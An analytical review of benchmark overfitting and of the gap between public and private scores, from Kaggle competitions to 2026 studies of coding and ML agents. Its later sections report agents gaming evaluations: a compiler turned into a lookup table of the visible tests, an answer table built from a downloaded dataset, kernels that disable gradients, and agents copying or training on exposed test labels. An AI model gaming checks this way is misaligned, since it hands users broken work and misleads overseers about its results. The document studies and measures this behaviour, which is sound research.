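Separating the effect of adaptation from that of a distribution gap requires a private test drawn from exactly the same data as the public one. Kaggle competitions usually provide this by splitting the test items at random into a public and a private part. Competitors submit answers for all the items without knowing which are which, and they see only the public score until the deadline. Any difference between a submission's two scores is then due only to adaptation and chance.

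In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 such competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In a speech recognition contest, competitors made 24,263 submissions against a public test of 3,171 recordings. With that many exact scores, the random-label trick would reach nearly 99% accuracy on a yes-or-no test of that size. In the real contest, the top tenth of submissions by public score tended to do slightly better on the private test than on the public one. In a contest about insurance purchases, the public scores of the top tenth were too high by only about 1 point.

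For the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues averaged the public–private gap over all submissions. In all but five, the average was between −2 and +2 points, and these averages were roughly symmetric around zero. Averaging over all submissions is a lenient measure because most of them are far from winning, but the gaps were also mostly small among the top tenth.

Reuse may still have caused some overfitting, even where the gaps were small. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large a gap chance alone would produce if each submission's mistakes were split at random between the two parts of the test data. In most of the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, which is the pattern adaptive reuse would produce.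 But with more than 100,000 test items, even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance. The calculation also treats submissions as independent, although many competitors use the same software.

In one of the five exceptions, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not a simple random split. Three others had a public or private part of only 90 to 209 items. In the fifth, about 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people, so the test was effectively much smaller than it looked. Roelofs and colleagues set these competitions aside as flawed, which is reasonable for testing whether reuse alone does damage. But many automated searches resemble the exceptions. An agent working on a database with 60 visible tests, for example, has fewer items than any of them. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for accuracy competitions.

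A later survey, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), likewise found that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

### Small gaps can still change the winner

Blum and Hardt, however, mention numerous Kaggle forum posts about inflated public scores, and Kaggle limits how often competitors can submit partly for this reason. In a Higgs boson detection contest with almost 2,000 participants, for example, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). The team said that it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score. The sharp peak in its public results at one setting does not appear in its private results.

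This is compatible with small gaps, because the top ten had similar scores. If fifty teams are within half a point of each other, an error of half a point can move a team by dozens of places. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores rather than ranks because chance alone can reorder near-equal submissions. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search engine benchmark, gives an example with a small private test. The best system on 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average, depending on the metric, when the researchers resampled 45 private queries.

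The ImageNet results show the reverse, since scores fell a lot but the order barely changed. At each step of a search, the order matters more because it decides which candidate survives. The absolute score matters when someone decides whether the result is good enough to use. Neither can replace the other, though swapping two near-equal candidates does little harm for either purpose.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

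Recht and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why heavily reused benchmarks have often stayed informative. Researchers may build only on clear improvements, somewhat as the Ladder algorithm does, and so use little of the information in the scores. Alternatively, the models people train may be too similar to one another for test scores to mislead much. Their data do not support one explanation over the other.

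Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, test a related idea on AI agents. They suspect that a good machine learning strategy can usually be described briefly, for example by naming a type of network, a training method and a few settings. Such a description is too short to encode the peculiarities of thousands of test items.

Agents make this testable because a researcher can start a fresh one with no memory of earlier work. Bertran and colleagues gave an *explorer* agent training data and had it edit its training program for up to several hundred rounds. After each edit, it received a public score from a validation set (data used to guide development), whose items it could not see. Each time it set a new record, another agent read its logs and wrote a summary of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A *reproducer* agent then built a model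 from only the summary and the training data. All the agents were instances of Claude Opus, and the eight datasets included census records, film reviews, photographs and text.

The explorer's public and private scores stayed close together on all eight datasets. With a 32-token summary, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's public score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On a language-modelling task, the researchers could shorten the summary to 16 tokens without hurting performance. At 8 tokens, the summary no longer included the batch size and two other settings, and performance dropped sharply.

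The 5% criterion is generous. In a control experiment, reproducers with a blank summary reached 91.1% on the film reviews and 79.2% on the census data, while the best models in a companion experiment reached 94.3% and 81.9%. An agent with no summary would therefore have come within 5% of the final result on these two datasets, so eight of the 38 successes provide little evidence about compression. The evidence is stronger on other datasets, such as a synthetic gene-expression dataset where the blank summary gave 62% and the final model 75%.

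### What one bit per attempt guarantees

The argument from short descriptions works like the proof for the Ladder. If the validation data can influence the final model only through one of |M| possible messages, at most |M| models could result. Except with probability δ, every public score is then within

ε = √(ln(2|M|/δ)/(2n))

of the true score, where n is the number of validation items.

This guarantee is weak for the 32-token summaries. If the agent's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, n is 5,000 and δ is 5%, the formula gives a bound of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, even nonsense. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

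Their second experiment restricts what the explorer can learn in the first place. After each attempt, it received a single bit, which told it whether the new model had beaten the best so far. They fixed a limit of 50 attempts and 7 improvements in advance. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the seventh can be reached in

C(49, 6) ≈ 14 million

ways, one for each choice of the six other successful attempts. Fourteen million possible histories is a small number here, because only its logarithm enters the formula. With 5,000 validation items, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Fifty exact scores would give a margin of roughly 20 points by the same reasoning.

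The limit on improvements is essential because Zheng's attack on the Ladder, which changed two answers at a time and kept every gain, would also work with one-bit feedback if it could continue forever. Here the limit would stop it after seven gains.

For the five datasets scored by accuracy, a sharper version of the formula gives margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the measured gaps between public and private scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, the explorer's private results with one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded those with full scores, over three runs with each type of feedback. Apparently most of the useful choices were between strategies that differed enough for a yes-or-no answer to distinguish them.

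Claude may have seen some of the validation items during training, since most of these datasets are public and well known, and that would bypass both restrictions. Bertran and colleagues argue against this because the explorer needed many rounds to improve and very short summaries failed, but they do not consider the question settled.

### An attempt to make the agents overfit

If compression explains the small gaps, a short summary should not be enough to reproduce a model that exploits the validation set. Bertran and colleagues tried to produce such models by telling the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy and letting it read the validation items and their labels. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or put wrong labels into the data.

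The agents soon began to train on the validation items. For 38 of 102 records, the public score was more than 10% better than the private one. In a typical run, the two scores rose together at first, and then the public score kept rising while the private score stalled or fell. Reproducers given a 128-token summary and no validation data tracked the private score, without the extra public gain. Flagging each record where the reproducer fell more than 5% short of the explorer caught all 38 inflated records and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

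This check is useful for detecting gross cheating, but it was almost certain to work in this experiment. The explorers gained their advantage by training on data that the reproducers did not have, so no summary could have passed it on. The experiment does not show whether the check would detect lucky gains that build up slowly from score feedback alone. A gap of 2 or 3 points from such gains would fall below both thresholds.

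### The MLE-bench dispute

MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 Kaggle competitions and measures how often they would have won a medal. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) compared using validation scores and test scores to choose an agent's final submission from everything it had tried. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026), choosing by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *ScienceFlow* (2026), apparently describing the same work, refers to a gap that can misdirect the search.

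The 9 to 13 points overstate what better selection could achieve, because choosing by test score also rewards luck on the test set, which no method could exploit without seeing the test scores. If 100 submissions were equally good, the one with the highest test score would still beat the average by 2.5 standard errors, which could be enough to win a medal on a crowded leaderboard.

*AIRA2* is the name of a newer agent as well as the paper, and Toledo is one of its lead authors, so the dispute is largely between a research group and its own earlier reading. The paper attributes the overfitting in earlier work to "evaluation noise rather than true data memorization". In the older systems, each agent wrote its own evaluation code, chose its own validation items and reported its own score. The new protocol takes all three tasks away from it. Before the search begins, the researchers divide the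 labelled data at random, once:

- 80% goes to the agents for training.
- 10% provides the public score. A separate program computes it, and the agents see the score but never the labels.
- 10% serves only to choose the final submission after the search has ended.

The researchers ran the agent on 30 of the competitions, three times each, with and without this protocol. They measured its percentile rank, the share of the human leaderboard it would have beaten:

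| Hours of search | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The standard errors are around 4 points, so the benefit is clear. The gains given in the paper's running text, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, don't match these results but support the same conclusion. Between 24 and 72 hours, the protected search kept improving while the unprotected search stalled. The evidence that the unprotected search got worse is much weaker, because it lost only half a point, far less than the standard error, and its rates of bronze, silver and gold medals all rose slightly.

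The comparison also can't show how much each factor contributed, because it removes several at once: the agents' choice of validation items, their faulty evaluation code, any opportunity to inflate their own scores, and the reuse of one set for both search and final choice.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues can isolate one of them. They also tried choosing the final submission by the public score, as the older systems did, and the result was only marginally worse than when they used the untouched 10%. Test performance rose steadily in both cases. If the search had mainly been fitting the quirks of its public items, test performance should have levelled off or fallen. This is good evidence against serious overfitting in these runs, but the runs were short by Kaggle's standards. They estimate that a conventional agent evaluates between 1 and 20 candidates a day on the heavier tasks. At that rate,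 eight agents working in parallel for three days would evaluate at most about 480 candidates. They expect that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing time.

### Noise is enough for Goodhart's law

Even if the diagnosis is right, the problem is still an instance of Goodhart's law. A search that keeps a candidate because it happened to be scored on an easy set of validation items is selecting for lucky errors. This is a plain case of regressional Goodhart, and it requires no memorisation.

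A fixed validation set helps because the luck of which items were chosen affects all candidates similarly. Suppose that 100 programs all have a true accuracy of 80% and each is tested on its own 1,000 random items. The standard error of each score is 1.26 points, so the winner's score is, on average, about 3.2 points above its true accuracy. Now suppose that they are all tested on the same 1,000 items, and that any two programs differ in correctness on only 4% of them. An unusually easy set then raises all the scores by similar amounts, and the winner's expected lead over the average score shrinks to about 1.1 points, even though the test is no larger.

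The drawback is that the search now reuses the same items at every step, which is the condition for adaptive overfitting. With a few hundred candidates and one score for each, the benefit seems to have outweighed this risk.

"Evaluation noise" in the paper also covers errors unrelated to sampling. In one competition, an agent had to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer, or a tie. Its evaluation code stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that uses this score will never replace the program, because no other program can score better.

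Such a bug behaves like the one exploit in a thousand from the earlier model of selection, so it matters more for long searches than lucky splits do. Hiding the evaluation code from the agents prevents it, but a larger validation set would not. *AIRA2* therefore changes the explanation for the gap and the remedy, but it does not undermine the claim that selecting on a flawed score goes wrong.

### One source of data, and labels out of reach

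In the Kaggle competitions, the experiments by Bertran and colleagues and the protected *AIRA2* runs, the public and private items came from the same random split, and nobody who chose the candidates could read the labels. Under these conditions, public and private scores can differ only because of chance and the little information that leaks through feedback. The new ImageNet test fits these conditions less well, since its images evidently differed somewhat from the old ones, and scores did fall on it.

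Results were worse when the public and private data came from different sources. In the Kaggle study, the accuracy competition with the largest gap lacked a proper random split. The failures in Smith's DNA experiment also involved two sources, since the public score used synthetic data and the private score used real DNA. The reassuring evidence also doesn't cover private coding tests that differ in kind from the public ones.

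The same agent that improved steadily on MLE-bench behaved differently when it could find the answers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran it on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning research, many of which use public datasets. The agent beat the best recorded result on 11 tasks, but the researchers read the code behind all 11 results and found that only six were legitimate. On a task about financial questions, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the answers to the test questions and built a lookup table. It scored 100%, compared with the previous record of 78%.

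## Does the gap grow when coding agents search for longer?

Coding agents often work under worse conditions than in the benchmarks that gave reassuring results. They can read the public tests, and the user needs the program to do more than those tests cover. Several 2026 studies measured the gap under such conditions, and one compared it after 10 and 100 search steps.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues, covers two kinds of task. The first is 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which an agent tries to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The public score is how much faster the new kernel runs on its own than a reference version does. For the private score, the researchers used the new kernel in training a complete model, which runs many different kernels repeatedly, and measured whether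 training got faster.

The second kind is ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems, such as scheduling and packing, that have no perfect answer. Their public score comes from a limited set of test cases and their private score from the full hidden set.

Three language models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) worked on every task for 100 steps, in three independent trials. At each step the agent edited the code and ran the public evaluation, and a tree search chose which version to build on. The researchers repeated this with four variants of a self-critique step, which would make about 2,400 runs.

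This study and *SpecBench* both come from Weco AI, a company that develops search agents. Its production agent has the same basic design as AIDE, one of the search strategies in *SpecBench*. Weco AI has a reason to present search as effective, which makes its unflattering results more believable. But it also has a reason to present reward hacking as a serious problem if its next agent does less of it.

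### From step 10 to step 100

At step 10, the share of kernel tasks with a public improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a private improvement. At step 100, the difference was 57.8 points.

This is the most direct evidence that the gap grows with the length of a search, but it doesn't show that the kernels got worse. The difference would have grown by the same amount if, for example, the share with a public improvement had risen from 50% to 95% and the share with a private improvement had risen from 23.6% to 37.2%. In that case, more kernels would make training faster at the end of the search than at the beginning. The share of publicly improved tasks can't fall during a search, because the best public score so far never falls, but the private share can. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps produce most of the real gains and that later steps increasingly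 select exploits. That fits the earlier example of a greedy search that runs out of edits that bring real gains, but the two differences alone can't confirm it. The paper gives no comparable figures over steps for ALE-Bench.

Its best-known numbers are a different statistic. The paper classes 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones as reward hacking, which it defines as a public improvement without a private one. For kernels, a failed private evaluation also counts. These rates pool the runs with and without self-critique. The paper's abstract describes the rise from 26.4 to 57.8 as a rise in the "percentage of reward hacking", which confuses the two statistics. If H is the share of runs that improved only publicly and R the share that improved only privately, then

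difference between the shares = H − R

If H is 73.8% and the difference is 57.8 points, R would have to be 16%, meaning that about one run in six would have sped up training without speeding up the kernel itself. That seems far too many, so the two figures probably cover different runs or follow slightly different rules.

The ALE-Bench rates are also imprecise because they come from only ten problems. Without self-critique, the rates ranged from 33% to 56% depending on the model, with margins of error of up to 19 points.

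### Honest gains that look like hacking

The kernel label can catch honest work, because one kernel is often a small part of training. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the training time and a new version runs s times as fast, the fraction of training time it saves is

f · (1 − 1/s)

For a kernel that takes 5% of the time, doubling its speed saves only 2.5% of the total. Small savings can easily disappear in the random variation of timing measurements. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1% of the training time (an assumed figure), some perfectly honest kernels will appear to bring no benefit:

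| Kernel's share of training time | Kernel speedup | Training time saved | Chance that the honest gain counts as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2× | 10% | almost none |
| 5% | 2× | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1.1× | 0.45% | 32% |
| 1% | 2× | 0.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 1.1× | 0.09% | 46% |

Timing noise affects the public score too. If 100 versions are all as fast as the reference, and each timing has a standard deviation of 1%, the best of them will look about 2.5% faster. Any speedup above 1.0× meets the paper's threshold for a public improvement, so that version would count.

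Noise can't explain the whole result. If timing errors are as likely to help as to hurt, a kernel that truly speeds up training fails the private test less than half the time. A failure rate of 73.8% therefore means that in at least 48% of the runs, the final kernel brought no real benefit in training.

Some of those kernels were probably exploits. Zhao and colleagues give two examples: an edit that disables gradients, which training uses to adjust the model, and one that works only for a narrow set of input sizes. Others may have been legitimate optimizations that didn't suit the rest of the program. For instance, a fast kernel might need its data in a different layout, and converting the data could take more time than the kernel saves. The label doesn't distinguish exploits from legitimate kernels that also fail to make training faster.

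The paper's measure of severity, the "hacking gap", is harder to defend for kernels. It is the public improvement minus the private one, both measured relative to the starting performance. The three models' average gaps were between 0.70 and 0.96. But if a kernel takes up 5% of training time, an honest change that doubles its speed would have a gap of 0.97, because the public improvement would be 100% and training would speed up by only 2.6%.

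*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, changed the label. It counts a kernel as hacking if the kernel is more than 1.02 times as fast when run alone and then either crashes in training or keeps less than half of that speedup there. The 2% margin removes many kernels that only had a lucky timing. The paper's description doesn't make clear whether the speedup in training is that of the kernel itself or of the whole training program, and this affects whether the threshold is fair. An honest kernel should pass easily if only its own speed is measured. If the whole program is measured, a kernel that doubles its speed would have to take up at least two thirds of the training time to pass.

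Under the new label, searches with one program ended in a misleading score on 21 of 38 combinations of kernel and model (55%), compared with 12 (32%) for a later version of the program. Both versions used the same language model and at most 20 steps, so the number of steps alone does not determine how often a search ends in a misleading score.

### Larger programs and larger gaps

*SpecBench* covers a wider range of software. Its 30 tasks go from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests of single features and 93 hidden tests that combine them. Zhao and colleagues carried out about 2,000 runs with three search strategies:

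- Linear revises one program repeatedly and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also revises one program repeatedly but keeps the version with the highest public score.
- AIDE grows a tree of programs. It usually builds on the one with the highest public score, by improving or debugging it, and it can also start a new draft.

Public scores were close to 100% in most settings, but private scores varied widely. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and its best private score with AIDE. For OpenCode, an open-source coding agent run with several models, AIDE produced the largest gap. No strategy reliably produced a smaller gap, and the choice of strategy mattered less than the choice of language model.

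The most quoted result is that the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues treat a longer program as a longer task, but a longer program doesn't necessarily involve a longer search. An agent could spend 100 steps on the JSON parser and only 10 on the operating system. The trend shows that large programs are riskier to build against a visible test suite, but it doesn't show whether further steps make the problem worse.

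Part of the trend may come from thinner testing. The larger tasks have about as many visible tests as the small ones, so each test has to cover far more code:

| Length of the reference program | Average length | Average number of visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

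The explanation in the paper is similar. As a program grows, the number of ways its parts can interact increases much faster than the number of tests for single features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. But most of the short tasks are in Python, while the long ones are all in C except for one in Go, so the data can't separate the effect of length from that of language.

### The gap over steps in *SpecBench*

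Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap at each search step, and the results are mixed. They report the average of the middle half of the runs to show typical behaviour and the 90th percentile to show the worst cases.

The typical gap never disappeared. It started smaller for Codex and Claude Code than for OpenCode, then increased late in the search. It grew in longer searches that used the AIDE or Linear strategy but stayed fairly flat with Autoresearch. The worst cases persisted throughout and often got worse. These results are good evidence against expecting an agent to turn a brittle program into a sound one just by searching longer, but weaker evidence that more steps generally mean a larger gap.

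The gap grows even with Linear, which returns the last version of the code rather than the one with the best score. To widen the gap, it is apparently enough that the agent reads the failed tests and edits the code to fix them.

The curves plot only the gap, not the public and hidden scores separately, so they don't show whether the programs got worse. But final public scores were nearly perfect, and once a program passes every public test, its gap can widen only if it fails more hidden tests. Some of the late increases in the gap therefore probably occurred because programs got worse.

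### A working compiler, discarded

One *SpecBench* search shows such damage. Codex was writing a C compiler under the AIDE strategy. At one point it had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

The agent then switched to the 2,900-line lookup table mentioned earlier. To build it, the agent compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and recorded what each one printed. Given a program, the new "compiler" computed a short fingerprint of its text, looked up the matching output and produced code that printed it. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

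AIDE chose the lookup table because its public score was higher. The user would have been much better off if the search had stopped earlier or returned the lower-scoring program. In terms of the four mechanisms, this exploit spread through selection, because the agent wrote both programs and the search strategy determined which one was kept.

Such exploits are rare in *SpecBench*. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the finished programs by type of failure, far more had features that didn't work together or mistakes in unusual cases. On the SQL database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which tables and columns a query was using. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join the employee and department tables and could group rows, but it couldn't group by a column that came from the join.

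The paper says that this agent was not deliberately reward hacking, although its own definition counts any positive gap as hacking. A positive gap is therefore not enough to show that an agent cheated deliberately. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks built so that agents could easily store the test answers or edit the test files. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. Hidden tests are better at measuring whether a program works than at showing how the agent produced it.

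A large gap can also arise under human supervision. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with human guidance. Its developers had measured progress with a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passed all of them. On *SpecBench*, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for the unsupervised AIDE searches on this task was 55 points.

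Nearly all of the C compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The test suite that guided its development contained only valid programs, so nothing had ever penalised this mistake.

The real gap is probably larger than 14.5 points. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 come from the same suite that the developers had used, so they weren't hidden for this compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149, a gap of about 31 points.

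### How much of a gap is luck?

These gaps mix the effects of exploits, mismatch and chance. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, mostly isolated chance. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each generation, the model proposed four new instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 separate items. Both sets came from the same source, so there was no simpler or narrower public test to exploit.

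After the first rewrite, most proposals did harm. Depending on the setting, only 4% to 39% truly improved on the current instruction. The loops nevertheless reported progress, and the gap between the two scores grew over the first generations. After 11 to 20 generations, it had increased by this much on average:

| Test items used for selection | Increase in the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 |
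| 64 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 1.7 |

A lucky score may also limit the effect of later luck, because the instruction that got it is harder to beat and the loop becomes less likely to accept a new one. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With 16 items, scores overstated the gain by about 9 points on average for instructions accepted in the first generation, and by about 5 for those that replaced an already selected instruction. The pattern fits their explanation, but they did not test the cause directly.

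The average *SpecBench* task has 59 visible tests, close to the middle row of the table. That row's increase of about 7 points is small compared with the gaps of 43 to 48 points with Claude Code, so chance is unlikely to be the main reason for them. The comparison is rough, because classifying questions is very different from writing a database.

Some studies find a gap but can't identify its cause. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models can improve a harness, the code that surrounds another model and controls how it works. In most cases, the submitted version scored lower on the test than the best validation score seen during the search. This could be due to overfitting through selection or to a difference between the validation and test items. The data can't separate the two, so the paper claims only that the best visible score is optimistic.

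*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that repeatedly revised the code for training a machine learning model, using written feedback based on a validation score. Within only 20 steps, its revisions came to fit the training data better at the expense of performance on other data. The paper calls this "meta-overfitting" because it comes from the revisions to the code, not from the ordinary training of any one model.

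### A gap after two dozen training runs

A proxy score can stop tracking real improvement even when a search tries few candidates. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that improved a 30-billion-parameter language model for a logic-puzzle competition. Each candidate required a full training run on a GPU cluster, so the search was limited to four rounds of eight candidates. In each round, one agent repeated a baseline to measure noise, and seven tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round.

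The public score was an internal development metric. The external target was the competition's leaderboard:

| Round | Internal metric | Leaderboard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

For the first two rounds, the internal score was an excellent guide to leaderboard performance. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness, and raised accuracy on them from a plateau of about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. Some candidates reached record internal scores of 0.93 to 0.94, but their leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

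The agents also tried the opposite, giving equation puzzles less weight. The model got worse at them by the internal metric, but the leaderboard score did not fall. Shi and colleagues conclude that equation puzzles were not what limited the model's real performance. In the fourth round, the system's instructions were no longer to raise the internal score but to try changes that might lower it while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The internal score fell by 0.04 and the leaderboard score rose by 0.01.

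By the end of the third round, the system had completed at most 24 training runs. The protected *AIRA2* search in the previous section could evaluate several hundred candidates without signs of serious overfitting. The difference probably comes from what the scores measured. In *AIRA2*, the public and private items came from one random split. Shi and colleagues say their feedback came from the same distribution as the objective, but their results are hard to reconcile with that. Either the internal metric weighted some puzzles wrongly, or the new training data resembled the internal test items too closely.

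The evidence comes from one campaign that nobody has repeated. The leaderboard scores have only two decimal places, and by the second round the noise between training runs was large enough to make small gains in the internal metric untrustworthy. The jump of 0.09 in the third round is much too large to be explained by noise or rounding, but the leaderboard's rise from 0.85 to 0.86 could easily be luck.

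The leaderboard score was not fully private either, because the system checked it after every round and used it as the final basis for choosing which changes to pursue. The 0.86 put the model eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on the public leaderboard on 1 June 2026, one point behind the leader. NVIDIA, which organised the competition, says final scoring used a separate private leaderboard.

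## Do more capable agents drift less?

In *SpecBench*, the gap between public and private scores depended more on the language model than on the search strategy. The results suggest that better models have smaller gaps. If that held reliably, the problem would shrink as models improved, but another 2026 study found that stronger models exploit a visible score more often.

### Smaller gaps in *SpecBench*

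Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, tended to have smaller average gaps. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, so the gaps differed because weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. The researchers also divided the models by their scores on SWE-bench, which tests agents on problems from real software projects. The weaker group produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs whose features didn't work together.

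When the public score is close to 100%, the gap is about 100% minus the private score. The smaller gap for stronger models therefore means that their programs pass more hidden tests. That is good for users, but it mostly reflects skill and is weak evidence of how willing a model is to take shortcuts. The trend also can't continue down to very weak models. Some of the C compilers in the study didn't work at all, and their gap was zero because they failed both sets of tests.

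Even strong models kept a gap. Claude Code's gap averaged more than 40 points, though it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the study. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU is a coarse measure of capability. The models also ran inside three different coding programs, so differences between the programs may explain part of the trend.

### Exposed labels and an impatient user

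*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested a different weakness. Agents were given machine learning tasks and could read a file containing the correct answers (labels) for the public evaluation. A simulated user watched only the public score and kept asking for a better one.

In a small initial trial, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to classify people's incomes from census records. Each model made five runs of up to ten rounds, with 600 training examples, 200 public test items and 200 private ones. The user set a target of 95% accuracy. In all ten runs, the agent eventually used the public labels as a shortcut, and the public score reached 100% while private accuracy stayed near 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first did this in round 1.4 and Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

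The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions: 10 with tables of data, 12 with text and 12 with images. A run works as follows:

1. The agent receives a weak but working program, training data and the public evaluation file with its labels. The instructions mention that a hidden evaluator will also score private items.
2. The agent takes up to ten actions, such as reading or editing a file, and then the system trains and scores the program.
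3. The simulated user reports the public score and demands an improvement.
4. The cycle repeats for up to 30 rounds, or until the public score is perfect.

Thirteen models attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues call a run exploitative if, in at least one round, the agent used the public labels to raise its score instead of improving the model in a way that carries over to private items. GPT-5 mini reviewed every round, and GPT-5.4 then inspected the rounds it had flagged.

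GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the agents under test, so four people labelled a sample of rounds to check its reliability. It agreed with the human majority on 197 of 214 rounds (92%). Of its 17 errors, 15 were missed exploits, so the reported rates are more likely too low than too high. One false alarm in 30 rounds would mislabel a run, but false alarms must have been rare, because the judges found no exploit in any of the 102 runs by Llama 3.3 70B.

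Exploits occurred in 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%), in every task and with 12 of the 13 models. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, but only 403 fits the paper's rates for each model family. In most exploitative rounds, the agent either copied the public labels into its predictions or trained on them.

### What the correlation shows

The tasks use different metrics, so Chen and colleagues measured capability by rank. Within each task, they ordered the K models by their best private score so far and converted a model's rank r into

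z = 1 − (r − 1)/(K − 1)

On each task, the best model gets a score of 1 and the worst gets 0. A model's capability is its average score over all tasks. The rank correlation between capability and exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The paper's headline figure of 0.77 was selected as the highest correlation at any number of rounds, so 0.72 is a fairer summary. With only 13 models, that estimate is imprecise, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.9.

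A comparison of the model families suggests that capability is only part of the explanation:

| Models | Exploitative runs | Average capability | Most common exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (4 models) | 61% | 0.62 | copying the labels |
| Claude (5 models) | 27% | 0.58 | training on the labels |
| Llama and DeepSeek R1 (4 models) | about 4% | lower | – |

The GPT and Claude models were about equally capable by this measure, but the GPT models exploited the labels more than twice as often. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between these nine models and the four older ones. If those four were also the weakest, the expected correlation would be 0.64 even with no relationship between capability and exploitation within each group.

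Differences in training may explain part of the contrast. Copying a column of labels takes little skill, so the older models probably could have done it. Zhao and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, by Thaman, in which additional reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

The exploits also affect the capability measure. An agent that copies the labels gets a perfect public score, which ends the run before it can improve its private score further. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97% of its runs, and its capability was only 0.58. Ending runs early lowers the correlation, but training on the public labels may raise it, because the extra examples can also improve performance on private items. In one text task, the public file would increase the training data by a fifth.

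### Politer users and later exploits

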